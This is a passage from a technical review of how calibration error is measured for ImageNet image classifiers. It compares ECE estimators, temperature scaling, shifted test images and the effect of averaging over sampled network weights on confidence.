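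Roelofs and colleagues tested binned estimates of calibration error in simulations where they knew the true error. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten networks, including a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-161 on ImageNet, and drew 1,000 artificial test sets from each fit. The binned estimate was too high or too low depending on the sample size and the number of bins, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size. Equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins for every binned measure they tried. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where confidences are concentrated more closely near 1.

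They also proposed a rule for choosing M from the data, called ECE-sweep. It starts with two equal-mass bins, adds one at a time, and uses the last number of bins before accuracy first falls from a lower-confidence bin to a higher-confidence one. The reasoning is that a network trained on NLL should be at least as accurate at higher confidence, so a dip is probably noise.

ECE-sweep's average bias was about 30% smaller than the debiased estimator's, but the debiased estimator did better on simulated classifiers with perfect calibration. The comparison somewhat favours ECE-sweep, because every calibration curve in the realistic simulations rises steadily with confidence, as ECE-sweep assumes.

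### Measures without bins

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) notes that even without bins, the true calibration error can jump after a tiny change in the predictions. A classifier that gives every image a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time has a true error of zero. If its confidence rises to 0.501 on the images it gets right and falls to 0.499 on the rest, the true error becomes 0.499, although each confidence moved by only 0.001. The computed ECE becomes 0.499 with 10 equal-width bins, which have a boundary at 0.5, but stays at 0 with 15 bins.

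*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different target, a classifier's distance from calibration, which is the smallest average change in its predictions that would make it perfectly calibrated. In the last example, this distance is at most 0.001. For the classifier with confidences of 0.91 and 0.99, it is at most 0.04, since changing both to 0.95 would make it calibrated.

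**Smooth ECE.** Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, developed a measure that tracks this distance. It works as follows:

1. For each image, subtract the confidence from 1 if the answer is right and from 0 if it is wrong.
2. At each level of confidence, average these differences over nearby images, giving closer ones more weight. The weights follow a bell curve, with an adjustment at 0 and 1.
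3. Average the absolute value of the smoothed differences, giving more weight to levels of confidence that are more common.

The width of the bell curve acts as the bin width. The method sets it automatically, in proportion to the calibration error. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) instead fixes it at 0.05, to stay close to earlier work with bins of that width. The guarantees at this setting are loose. If the smooth ECE is 0.03, the distance from calibration could be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.08.

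**Cumulative differences.** Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues avoid both bins and smoothing. They sort the images by confidence and keep a running total of the same differences, divided by n:

Cₖ = (1/n) Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ (aⱼ − p̂ⱼ).

They plot Cₖ against k/n. The slope over any stretch of the graph is accuracy minus confidence for the images in that stretch, so a falling line means overconfidence and a flat line means good calibration. For a single score, they suggest the range, which is the highest point minus the lowest, counting the starting point of zero.

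For the three-group classifier with an ECE of 0.062, the line falls throughout and the range is also 0.062. For the altered version with an ECE of 0.082, the line rises to 0.030 and then falls to −0.022, so the range is 0.052. The classifier with confidences of 0.91 and 0.99 has a range of 0.04, even though its ECE with 10 bins is zero. The range can detect errors that cancel out within a bin, but it is smaller than the true calibration error when overconfidence and underconfidence alternate.

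Its noise floor is about half that of a 15-bin ECE. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the expected range is about 1.6 · √(p(1 − p)/n). With p(1 − p) = 0.15, this is 0.003 for 50,000 images and 0.019 for 1,000.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues tried both approaches on a ResNet-18 with ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. For all images together, the binned errors changed little between 8 and 1,024 bins. For single classes such as "night snake" or "sunglasses", with about 1,300 images each, the errors varied greatly with the number of bins. Their binned error weights each bin by its width instead of its share of the images, so sparsely filled bins count for more than in the usual ECE, which would probably have been steadier.

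**V-ECE.** Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate the calibration error by testing whether one can predict the direction of the classifier's mistakes. Applied to top-class confidence, the procedure is:

1. Split the test images into five parts.
2. On four of them, fit a model that predicts accuracy from confidence.
3. For each image in the fifth part, check whether this model puts accuracy above or below the stated confidence. Record aᵢ − p̂ᵢ if above and p̂ᵢ − aᵢ if below.
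4. Repeat with each part held out in turn, and average the results.

Suppose the classifier is overconfident by 0.05 at some level of confidence. Images at that level contribute 0.05 on average if the fitted model correctly predicts "below", and −0.05 if it wrongly predicts "above". The held-out labels had no influence on the prediction, so noise cannot systematically inflate the result. The expected value is at most the true calibration error, before the authors replace negative totals with zero. The method can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

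V-ECE was compared with 16 other estimators on two-class problems with known calibration errors. For the absolute error, which corresponds to ECE, a variant of V-ECE with a simpler fitted model was slightly more accurate than the default. The default was statistically tied with plain ECE using 15 equal-mass bins. On problems with 3 to 26 classes, V-ECE measured calibration over the whole list of probabilities. It was the most accurate of five estimators on these problems and recovered a median of 72% of the true absolute error.

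The classifiers worked on tabular data, not images, and a separate model generated the "true" labels, so the results may not carry over to ImageNet. They still suggest that equal-mass bins remain a reasonable choice for top-class calibration, and that V-ECE's main advantage is in measuring calibration over all classes.

### What a low ECE leaves out

Even with these methods, ECE covers only the top class, and the omitted probabilities can matter a great deal. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* gives the example of a diagnosis system that assigns a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. A doctor would want the second figure to be accurate too. Gruber and Buettner show that ECE, top-label error and class-wise error can all be zero while the full list of probabilities is far from calibrated, so class-wise error helps but is not sufficient. NLL and the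 Brier score are strictly proper, so they reward an accurate full list.

These two scores also penalize the useless classifier that gives every ImageNet class a probability of 0.001. Its ECE is zero, but its NLL is ln 1000 = 6.9 and its Brier score is 0.999. A classifier that always gave the true class a probability of 0.5 would have an NLL of 0.69.

A less obvious version of the same problem could be mistaken for successful recalibration. If we keep the top classes predicted by the PyTorch ResNet-50, which has an accuracy of 76.13%, and replace every confidence with 0.7613, all 50,000 validation images fall into one bin and the ECE is zero. On new images of the same kind, the ECE would average about 0.0015, well below the 15-bin floor, even though the confidence no longer distinguishes easy photographs from hard ones.

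Smooth ECE has the same weakness, as *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) points out. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) therefore plots sharpness together with calibration. In its ImageNet-style comparisons of recalibration methods, two of the methods were much harder to compare when the smooth ECE plots left out sharpness.

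### Wrong and ambiguous labels

A wrong test label usually turns a correct answer into an apparent mistake. Let b be the chance that the recorded label matches the network's top class when that class is truly correct, and a the chance that it matches when the class is truly wrong. If these chances do not depend on confidence, then

measured accuracy = a + (b − a) · true accuracy.

Suppose b = 0.95 and a = 0.01. At a confidence of 0.80, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have a measured accuracy of 0.762 and seem overconfident by 0.038. At a confidence of 0.99, it would seem overconfident by 0.049. More test images would not help, because they would contain the same proportion of label errors.

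The recheck of ImageNet's test labels found errors in 5 of 1,500 images, or 0.3%. Errors at that rate would shift accuracy by at most about 0.003, which is less than the noise floor for 50,000 images and 15 bins.

When a photograph shows several of the listed objects, the calibration error also depends on whether confidence refers to the recorded label or to the presence of the named object in the picture. Suppose a picture shows a desk and a keyboard, and the recorded label is equally likely to be either. A network that gives each a probability of 0.5 is calibrated against the recorded labels. If either answer counts as correct, the same network is always right and is underconfident by 0.5. If a tenth of the test images were like this, overall accuracy would differ by 0.05 between the two ways of scoring.

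Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, correct ECE for wrong labels in two-class problems. They reverse the formula above, replacing each recorded outcome A with (A − a)/(b − a), and then compute the binned ECE as usual. In the example, this restores the measured accuracy of 0.762 to 0.80.

Hanada and Futami need several independent annotations of each image to estimate a and b without true labels, but ImageNet's standard validation set has only one label per image. They also assume that error rates do not vary with confidence within each true class. This seems doubtful for ImageNet, where similar dog breeds are probably hard for both networks and annotators. Hanada and Futami warn that recalibrating on uncorrected labels can worsen calibration against the true labels.

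### Whether the choice of measure changes the ranking

The choice of calibration measure has changed which recalibration method ranks first. Nixon and colleagues used 32 measures to rank eight methods on a CIFAR-10 network, and six of the eight came first under at least one measure. Temperature scaling came first under four measures, including standard ECE. Replacing equal-width bins with equal-mass bins, with no other change, moved temperature scaling from first to fifth.

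The number of bins also mattered, especially for equal-width measures. The average correlation between rankings at different numbers of bins was 0.37 for equal-width measures and 0.59 for equal-mass ones, where 1 means identical rankings.

Their ImageNet results include a reversal between standard histogram binning, which pools all classes, and a version that treats each class separately.

| Recalibration on ImageNet | ECE | Error computed class by class |
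|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0669 | 0.2237 |
| Histogram binning | 0.0147 | 0.1810 |
| Histogram binning per class | 0.0831 | 0.1561 |

The per-class version is worse than no recalibration by ECE but the best of the three by the class-by-class measure. Much of the second column could be noise, however, because the noise floor is about 0.10 with only ten images in a bin. The disagreement between the two measures doesn't show which version is better calibrated.

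Roelofs and colleagues tested how often a measure can be used to select the best method among histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to the confidences. They used their fitted curves to determine which method was best. Selecting by standard ECE gave the best method for three of ten networks, and selecting by ECE-sweep gave it for seven. Both measures led to the wrong choice for the two ImageNet networks, which are the cases that matter most here.

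A more accurate estimate of the error does not guarantee a better ranking of models either. Berta and colleagues ranked eight models on each of their data sets, and V-ECE gave the best order for problems with several classes. For the absolute error on two-class problems, estimators fitted and scored on the same data ranked the models better, even though most of these estimators usually overestimated the error. A bias that is similar for all the models has little effect on their order.

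Large differences in ECE are much safer to trust. The fall from 0.0669 to 0.0147 in the table is about seven times the noise floor for 25,000 images and 15 bins. A difference of 0.003 between two methods is smaller than that floor, and a different set of bins could easily reverse it. Resampling the test images many times and computing both methods' ECE on each sample shows whether chance alone could explain such a difference, but not whether another measure would give the same result.

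## What is measured on ImageNet with fixed weights

Drawing weights at random is worthwhile only if it improves on an ordinary network, whose weights are fixed. In 2017, ordinary ImageNet networks had a calibration error of about 0.06, which researchers attributed to overconfidence. Several of the more accurate networks released since then are underconfident. Temperature scaling removes most of the error in both cases, provided the test images resemble those used to fit the temperature.

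### The 2017 measurements

Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-161, another convolutional network with many shortcuts between layers, according to their original recipes.

| Network | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 77.69% | 0.0548 | 0.0186 | 0.8961 | 0.8657 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.43% | 0.0628 | 0.0199 | 0.9338 | 0.8885 |

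The ECE of both networks fell by at least four times the noise floor of 0.008 for 25,000 test images and 15 bins, so the improvement is real. More flexible corrections did no better. Vector scaling, which fits a separate multiplier for each class, left the ResNet-152 with an ECE of 0.0223. Its multipliers were almost equal, which made it nearly equivalent to temperature scaling. Histogram binning, applied one class at a time, reduced the ECE only to 0.0436. It also changed the top class for many images, which raised the network's error rate from 22.31% to 48.10%.

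Calibration errors in the same paper are much larger on CIFAR-100, where a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 0.1653 before scaling and 0.0126 after. Part of the difference is probably due to the size of the training sets. CIFAR-100 has only 45,000 training images in this set-up, which a large network can fit almost perfectly, while ImageNet has 1.28 million. Results on CIFAR-100 may exaggerate how much calibration can be improved on ImageNet.

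### How training makes a network overconfident

Training minimises the NLL on the training images. Once a network ranks the true class first for every training image, it can lower this NLL further by scaling up all its logits, without learning anything new about the images.

Suppose there are two classes and the top logit always leads the other by 2, which gives a confidence of 0.88. If every training image is classified correctly, the training NLL is 0.127. Doubling the logits raises the lead to 4 and the confidence to 0.98, and lowers the training NLL to 0.018. On new images, where the network is right 80% of the time, the same change raises the NLL from 0.53 to 0.82. The best lead for the new images would be 1.39, which gives a confidence of 0.80, but minimizing the training NLL does not move the network back towards it. Dividing the doubled logits by a temperature of 2.9 would correct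 the confidence.

Guo and colleagues observed this while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes through the training images, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by a factor of ten. Test error and NLL both dropped immediately. NLL then rose again while test error continued to fall, from 29% to 27%. Because the network's probabilities got worse as its accuracy improved, selecting the most accurate version tends to yield an overconfident one. The temperature needed to correct the network also rose throughout training.

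They then varied four features of the networks, again on CIFAR-100:

- **Depth.** ECE grew substantially as they added layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer.
- **Width.** ECE also grew as they added filters to a 14-layer ResNet.
- **Batch normalization.** This technique standardises the values inside a network over each batch of training images. It made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, at high and low learning rates alike.
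- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights. In a 110-layer ResNet, increasing it continued to reduce ECE well beyond the setting with the best accuracy.

The effects of depth, width and weight decay are consistent with the explanation above. Larger networks can fit the training images more completely, and a penalty on large weights discourages large logits. The effect of batch normalization is harder to explain, and the paper does not claim that any of the four causes miscalibration. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviews the later literature and finds that overfitting is often suspected. It also lists many changes to training meant to prevent overconfidence, with conflicting reports about whether they work.

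### Accurate networks that are better calibrated

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families and found that larger, more accurate networks are not always more overconfident. Vision transformers (ViT), MLP-Mixer and BiT were all more accurate and better calibrated than the 2017 networks. BiT is a family of ResNets first trained on very large image collections. The other two families do not use convolutions, the small sliding filters that ResNets are built from. A ViT cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them in every layer, while MLP-Mixer processes patches with plain fully connected layers.

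The differences between families were clearer after temperature scaling. The BiT models were then in line with the 2017 ResNets, while ViT and MLP-Mixer had a lower ECE than BiT at the same accuracy. Within most families, the larger models had a somewhat higher ECE and a lower error rate. This is a weaker version of the 2017 trend, and it seldom matters in practice. The larger of two BiT models, for example, had an error rate 0.08 lower and an ECE 0.009 higher. For a user who pays one price for each wrong answer and another for each image passed to a person, the larger model was cheaper even when up to 70% of the images were passed on.

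The amount of data used for the first round of training, called pretraining, made little difference to BiT after temperature scaling.

| Pretraining images | ECE, smaller BiT (R50x1) | ECE, larger BiT (R101x3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 0.0185 | 0.0272 |
| 12.8 million | 0.0182 | 0.0311 |
| 300 million | 0.0185 | 0.0236 |

The smaller model's ECE of 0.0185 leaves little room to detect any effect of pretraining, because a perfectly calibrated classifier could score as much as 0.015 with 100 bins and 40,000 test images. With 100 bins, the more accurate BiT models tended to have higher ECE. This trend reversed with 5,000 bins of eight images each, because noise inflates ECE more for less accurate models.

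A larger survey makes it doubtful that architecture plays a major part in the calibration differences between model families. Minderer and colleagues had suggested that it does because neither size nor pretraining explained those differences.

### A survey of 523 classifiers

*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) measured the ECE of 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, using 15 equal-width bins. Across all of them, ECE had almost no correlation with accuracy or with the number of weights. Within a single family the correlation was often strong, but its direction varied. ECE rose with size among the DLA networks, a convolutional family, and fell with size among the XCiT transformers, so a study of only a few families could find either trend.

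The best-calibrated model in the survey was a small vision transformer, ViT-T/16, with an ECE of 0.0054. This is about the noise floor for 50,000 images and 15 bins, so the test could hardly distinguish the model from a perfectly calibrated classifier. Vision transformers from several other training recipes had unremarkable calibration, even with similar amounts of data. The number of training images cannot explain the difference, because one of the successful recipes used no pretraining. Strong augmentation (altering the training images at random) doesn't seem to explain it either. Galil and colleagues compared the settings of the successful recipes and found no clear explanation.

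In the survey, distillation consistently improved calibration. This technique trains a network to reproduce the output probabilities of another network, its teacher. In comparisons between pairs of models that differed only in whether one technique was used, distillation lowered ECE more than pretraining on a larger collection, adversarial training or training on partly labelled images. It helped even when the teacher was much worse calibrated than the student. CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, was also well calibrated. With an added classification layer, its best version had an ECE of 0.013, lower than that of 96% of the other models.

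Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of most models but raised it for some, even on ordinary images. Fitting the temperature by minimizing NLL does not guarantee a lower ECE, and a network that is already well calibrated has little room to improve.

The survey also measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. A low ECE does not guarantee a high AUROC. Among the XCiT models without distillation, those with a higher AUROC tended to be worse calibrated. Good separation can matter a lot to someone who acts only on confident answers. One vision transformer was more than 95% accurate on the half of the images where its confidence was highest. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network with a higher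 overall accuracy, could not reach 95% at any confidence threshold.

Temperature scaling can change AUROC because it can change the order of images by confidence, even though it never changes the order of the classes for an image. Suppose one image has a single rival class whose logit is 2 below the top one, and another has 999 rivals whose logits are all 9 below. Their confidences are 0.88 and 0.89. At a temperature of 2, they become 0.73 and 0.08. In the survey, temperature scaling mostly improved AUROC, but tended to lower it for models that needed a temperature above 1, the usual correction for overconfidence.

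### Networks that are underconfident

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, measured the calibration of six ready-made networks using 15 equal-mass bins. They fitted calibration corrections on 10% of the validation images and tested on the other 90%. ImageNet-21k and ImageNet-22k are larger versions of ImageNet with more than 20,000 classes.

| Network | Type | Group in the study | Pretraining |
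|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | older | none |
| Swin-S3-B | transformer | older | none |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | older | ImageNet-21k |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | newer | ImageNet-22k |
| BEiT-B/16 | transformer | newer | ImageNet-22k, partly by filling in hidden patches |
| EVA-S/14 | transformer | newer | ImageNet-22k, by filling in hidden patches |

The three newer networks were more accurate than the older ones, had a higher ECE and were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094. If it was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 0.77. The vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. The correction for overconfidence went too far in these three networks, though Berta and colleagues' 2026 paper on V-ECE still describes the problem as only partly corrected in later architectures.

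Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and the vision transformer's from 0.038 to 0.021. Nearly all of the difference between the two networks before scaling came from one poorly chosen parameter, the temperature. The difference of 0.005 after scaling is about the size of the noise floor, so it is too small to rank them reliably.

Hekler and colleagues interpret their results as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration in recent networks. Six networks are too few to establish this, given that the survey of 523 found almost no overall correlation. The finding that accurate networks can be clearly underconfident is much better supported, and it also held with 25 and 50 bins.

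Temperature scaling worked on the other networks but barely changed Swin's ECE. The paper suggests that something in Swin's design may be responsible. Another possibility is that Swin is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others, which a single temperature cannot correct. Isotonic regression and splines, which fit a curve instead of one number, gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling for all six networks.

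*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and data set, eight of them on ImageNet. It ranked the methods by proper scores, such as the Brier score, instead of by ECE. Smooth functions again beat methods based on bins, and with many classes it was important to use a method designed for them. A study that compares stochastic weights only with an uncorrected network, or with histogram binning, is therefore using a weak baseline.

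### Why the training recipe matters

Convolutions do not determine whether a network is over- or underconfident. ConvNeXt uses them and BEiT and EVA do not, but all three are underconfident. Pretraining on a larger dataset is not enough to explain the underconfidence either, because the older vision transformer was also pretrained on one and is not underconfident. Hekler and colleagues name architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularization as possible causes, and note that separating their effects would require training many networks that differ in one respect at a time.

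Such experiments exist for label smoothing, a common way to regularize training. In ordinary training, the target probability for the true class is 1. Label smoothing spreads a small share of the target, such as 0.1, evenly over all the classes. With that share and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the true class and 0.0001 for every other class. The training loss is then lowest when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by 9.1, and enlarging the logits further increases the loss. This removes the incentive that produced overconfidence in the two-class example. A network that matched these targets exactly would have a confidence of 0.90 on every training image. If its confidence were the same on new photographs and it classified 97% of them correctly, it would be underconfident by 0.07.

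Minderer and colleagues trained several copies of one convolutional network, EfficientNet-B4, with different amounts of label smoothing and tested them on ImageNet-C. More smoothing lowered confidence, so the differences in confidence came from training, not architecture. Before temperature scaling, the best-calibrated copies had some smoothing, and the best amount depended on how badly the images were corrupted. After temperature scaling, the copy without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. ResNets behaved similarly. Smoothing had mostly shifted confidence, as a temperature does, but the size of the shift was not fitted.

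Mixup probably works in a similar way. It blends two training photographs and their labels, so a picture that is 70% goldfish and 30% tusker has targets of 0.7 and 0.3. Training then rewards full confidence on fewer examples. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) cites evidence that mixup improves calibration but can leave a network underconfident. Distillation also replaces targets of 0 and 1 with intermediate values, which may be part of why it helps, although Galil and colleagues do not establish the reason.

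Whether a trained network is overconfident therefore depends on the balance between the pressure towards larger logits and the parts of the training recipe that limit them. The architecture alone does not determine this. PyTorch's two sets of ResNet-50 weights come from different recipes, and one could well need a temperature above 1 and the other a temperature below 1.

### What happens on shifted images

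Whether a network is over- or underconfident on ordinary images matters a great deal once the images change. Hekler and colleagues tested their six networks on three kinds of shifted images, using the corrections fitted on ordinary validation images. Their version of ImageNet-C has 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity, or 95 test sets. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 newer photographs gathered by ImageNet's original procedure. ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

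| Test images | ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, uncorrected | ResNet-50, ViT and Swin, uncorrected | Effect of the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ECE falls as severity rises | ECE rises with severity | Help the newer networks at severities 1 and 2, then help less; harm EVA at 4 and 5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | ECE 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on ordinary images | ECE 0.016 to 0.051 higher | Help ConvNeXt, ResNet-50 and ViT; harm EVA; barely change Swin |
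| ImageNet-A | ECE roughly stable, slightly lower for ConvNeXt | ECE much higher | Harm ConvNeXt and EVA; help ResNet-50 and ViT, but less than on ImageNet-V2; barely change Swin |

Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, compared with no correction. The more flexible corrections also worsened EVA's calibration at these levels. Their advantage over temperature scaling shrank as the shift grew, and for the vision transformer at severity 5, temperature scaling was better than both isotonic regression and splines.

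These results occur because shifts reduce accuracy more than confidence, which makes an overconfident network's calibration worse but brings an underconfident network closer to the diagonal. Temperature scaling removes the underconfidence that would have offset the shift. For example, if a network has an accuracy of 0.86 and a mean confidence of 0.77 on ordinary images, a temperature below 1 raises its confidence to 0.86. If blur then reduces accuracy to 0.60, confidence might be 0.62 without the correction and 0.72 with it, so the correction increases the gap from 0.02 to 0.12. For an overconfident network, the correction lowers confidence and so still helps on shifted images, though usually not enough to remove the gap. This fits the improvements for ResNet-50 and the vision transformer.

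ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shifts, so a correction that raises its confidence should have helped. On ImageNet-A, the correction presumably overshot and turned modest underconfidence into larger overconfidence.

A falling ECE is therefore poor evidence that a network copes well with shifts. Minderer and colleagues had already seen ECE fall as corruption became more severe in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the one family in their study trained with label smoothing. They argued that such networks are merely tuned to heavily corrupted images, which makes their calibration worse on clean ones. After temperature scaling, this family's ECE rose with severity, as it did for every other family. ImageNet-A's photographs were picked because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so that network is bound to do badly on them and comparing it with newer networks is unfair.

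Networks still differ in calibration under shift. In the tests by Hekler and colleagues, the newer networks had a lower ECE than the older ones even after correction and under severe shifts. Minderer and colleagues found that the ECE of ViT and MLP-Mixer rose more slowly on ImageNet-C than that of other families, both before and after temperature scaling. In most families, larger models were also better calibrated under shift, the reverse of the trend on ordinary images. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and a set of drawings and other renditions, more accurate models tended to be better calibrated.

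Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling for practical use. Their results support this on ordinary images and ImageNet-V2, but on ImageNet-A the network was better calibrated without temperature scaling. Whether to apply it depends on how far the user expects the images to drift, which the user cannot learn from ordinary validation images.

The advantage may also disappear after retraining. In the same study, Hekler and colleagues adapted ConvNeXt, BEiT, ResNet and ViT to photographs of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images in 15 ways. This time ECE rose with the error rate for all four networks, including the newer ConvNeXt and BEiT. Only the last layer of each architecture had changed, so the researchers attribute the unusual behaviour on ImageNet to training, especially pretraining on huge numbers of similar photographs.

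## How averaging over sampled weights changes confidence

Averaging over sampled weights lowers confidence most on images where the sampled networks disagree, whereas temperature scaling divides the logits by the same number for every image. Averaging works the same way wherever the weights come from, so most of the theory below applies to every method with stochastic weights and to deep ensembles.

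### The posterior predictive average

Bayesian inference starts from a prior p(w), which describes how plausible each setting w of the weights is before training. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the labels in the training data D. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to get the posterior:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w).

The probability of class k for a new image x is then the average of the networks' probabilities over the posterior:

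p(k | x, D) = ∫ p(k | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. The integral has no exact solution for a deep network, so the model average approximates it with M draws w₁, …, w_M:

p̄ₖ = (1/M) Σₘ p(k | x, wₘ).

All draws count equally in this sum, because plausible weights already turn up more often among them.

The averaging comes after the softmax, and this order affects the confidence. Suppose there are two classes, A and B. One draw of the weights puts A's logit 4 above B's, and another puts it 1 below. The softmax gives A probabilities of 0.98 and 0.27, which average to 0.63. Averaging the logits first would give A a lead of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, which would hide much of the disagreement between the draws.

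### Why the average is less confident than its draws

Let c be the top class of the model average. No draw can give c a higher probability than it gives its own top class, so

maxₖ p̄ₖ = (1/M) Σₘ p(c | x, wₘ) ≤ (1/M) Σₘ maxₖ p(k | x, wₘ).

The confidence of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average confidence of the individual draws. The two are equal only if the top class of the averaged prediction is also a top class of every draw. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) uses this inequality to study ensembles.

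| | Class A | Class B | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Draw 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Draw 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Model average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The three draws have a mean confidence of 0.73, but their averaged prediction has a confidence of only 0.60. The whole drop comes from draw 3, which gives B a probability of 0.7 and A only 0.3. If draw 3 had given A a probability of 0.55, A would have been the top class in all three draws, and both figures would have been 0.68.

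The inequality compares the averaged prediction with the predictions of the individual draws, not with that of the mean network, which uses the mean weights and is what one would otherwise use. Averaging can still make a classifier more confident than its mean network. Consider a toy network whose logit is the square of its only weight, and suppose the weight is 2 or −2 with equal chance. Both draws have a logit of 4 and a confidence of 0.98, so their average also has a confidence of 0.98. The mean weight is 0, which gives the mean network a confidence of only 0.5.

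The model average is less confident than the mean network in a simpler case, with two classes and a logit that varies symmetrically around the mean network's positive value, m. Draws with logits of m + t and m − t are then equally likely. The curve that turns logits into probabilities flattens out as the logit grows, so the lower draw loses more probability than the higher one gains. *Progression to the mean* (Sadatsafavi and Riley, 2026) describes this effect in statistical models of patients' risk, where averaging over the uncertain coefficients pulls the predicted risks towards 0.5. In its simulations with small and medium samples, averaging made the predictions more useful for treatment decisions, as much as a noticeably larger sample would have.

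### Why calibrated draws can give an underconfident average

Suppose two networks classify images into two equally common classes, and their errors are independent. Each has a confidence of 0.8 on every image and is right 80% of the time, so both are calibrated.

- They agree on 68% of the images. The average then has a confidence of 0.8, but the shared answer is right 94% of the time (0.64/0.68), because two independent sources support it.
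- They disagree on the other 32%. The average gives each class 0.5, and either answer is right half the time.

The average is still right on 80% of the images, but its mean confidence is only 0.704. Its ECE is therefore 0.096, although each network had an ECE of zero.

Wu and Gales give a more general version of this argument. If the draws are calibrated overall, their mean confidence equals their mean accuracy. Averaging their predictions cannot raise mean confidence, so if the average is more accurate than the draws, it must be underconfident. This result covers only mean confidence and overall accuracy, not each bin separately.

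The effect on ECE therefore depends on where the draws started. Suppose averaging raises accuracy from 0.76 to 0.78 and lowers mean confidence by 0.03:

| Draws | Mean confidence of draws | Confidence minus accuracy, draws | Mean confidence of average | Confidence minus accuracy, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.82 | +0.06 | 0.79 | +0.01 |
| Calibrated | 0.76 | 0 | 0.73 | −0.05 |
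| Underconfident | 0.70 | −0.06 | 0.67 | −0.11 |

For two classes, one can prove that the average is underconfident without assuming anything about accuracy. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, define a score that we can rewrite as

S = mean of (2p̂ᵢ − 1)(p̂ᵢ − aᵢ),

where p̂ᵢ is the confidence on image i and aᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. S is the average overconfidence, with more weight on confident answers. It is zero for a calibrated classifier and negative for an underconfident one. They show that

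S(average) = mean S of the draws − 2V,

where V is the variance of the draws' probabilities for one of the classes, averaged over the images. In the example with two networks, V is 0.029, so S falls from 0 to −0.058. If the draws are calibrated and their probabilities differ at all, S is negative and the average cannot be calibrated. With more classes, averaging can also destroy calibration, and *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) extends this warning to learned ways of combining classifiers.

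Experiments also show that averaging calibrated networks can produce underconfident predictions. Wu and Gales calibrated several kinds of network on CIFAR-100 with temperature scaling, then averaged the predictions of networks of the same kind. The averages were underconfident for LeNet, DenseNet and ResNet. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) reports a similar result for networks that forecast the El Niño climate cycle. The single networks were well calibrated, but the ensembles had a worse ECE than almost all of their members because their confidence was too low.

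Rahaman and Thiery tested two stochastic-weight methods on CIFAR-100, averaging 20 draws for each. They used networks trained with mixup, which tends to make them underconfident. Averaging raised ECE from 0.033 to 0.055 for SWAG, which samples weights from a distribution fitted to the path of a training run, and from 0.049 to 0.091 for Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Averaging could also worsen calibration on ImageNet, where several of the most accurate ready-made networks are already underconfident.

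The remedy is to average the networks' probabilities first and then fit a temperature T. The average has no logits, so one raises each averaged probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Wu and Gales did this for four kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-100. Fitting the temperature reduced the ECE of the LeNet ensemble from 0.116 to 0.022 and that of the ResNet ensemble from 0.032 to 0.018. It left one DenseNet ensemble at 0.016, close to the noise floor of about 0.012 for 10,000 test images and 15 bins. Calibrating each network before averaging is less reliable, because averaging then lowers the confidence again.

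### How much confidence falls on one image

With two classes, let a be the lead of the first class's logit over the second. The probability of the first class is

sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)).

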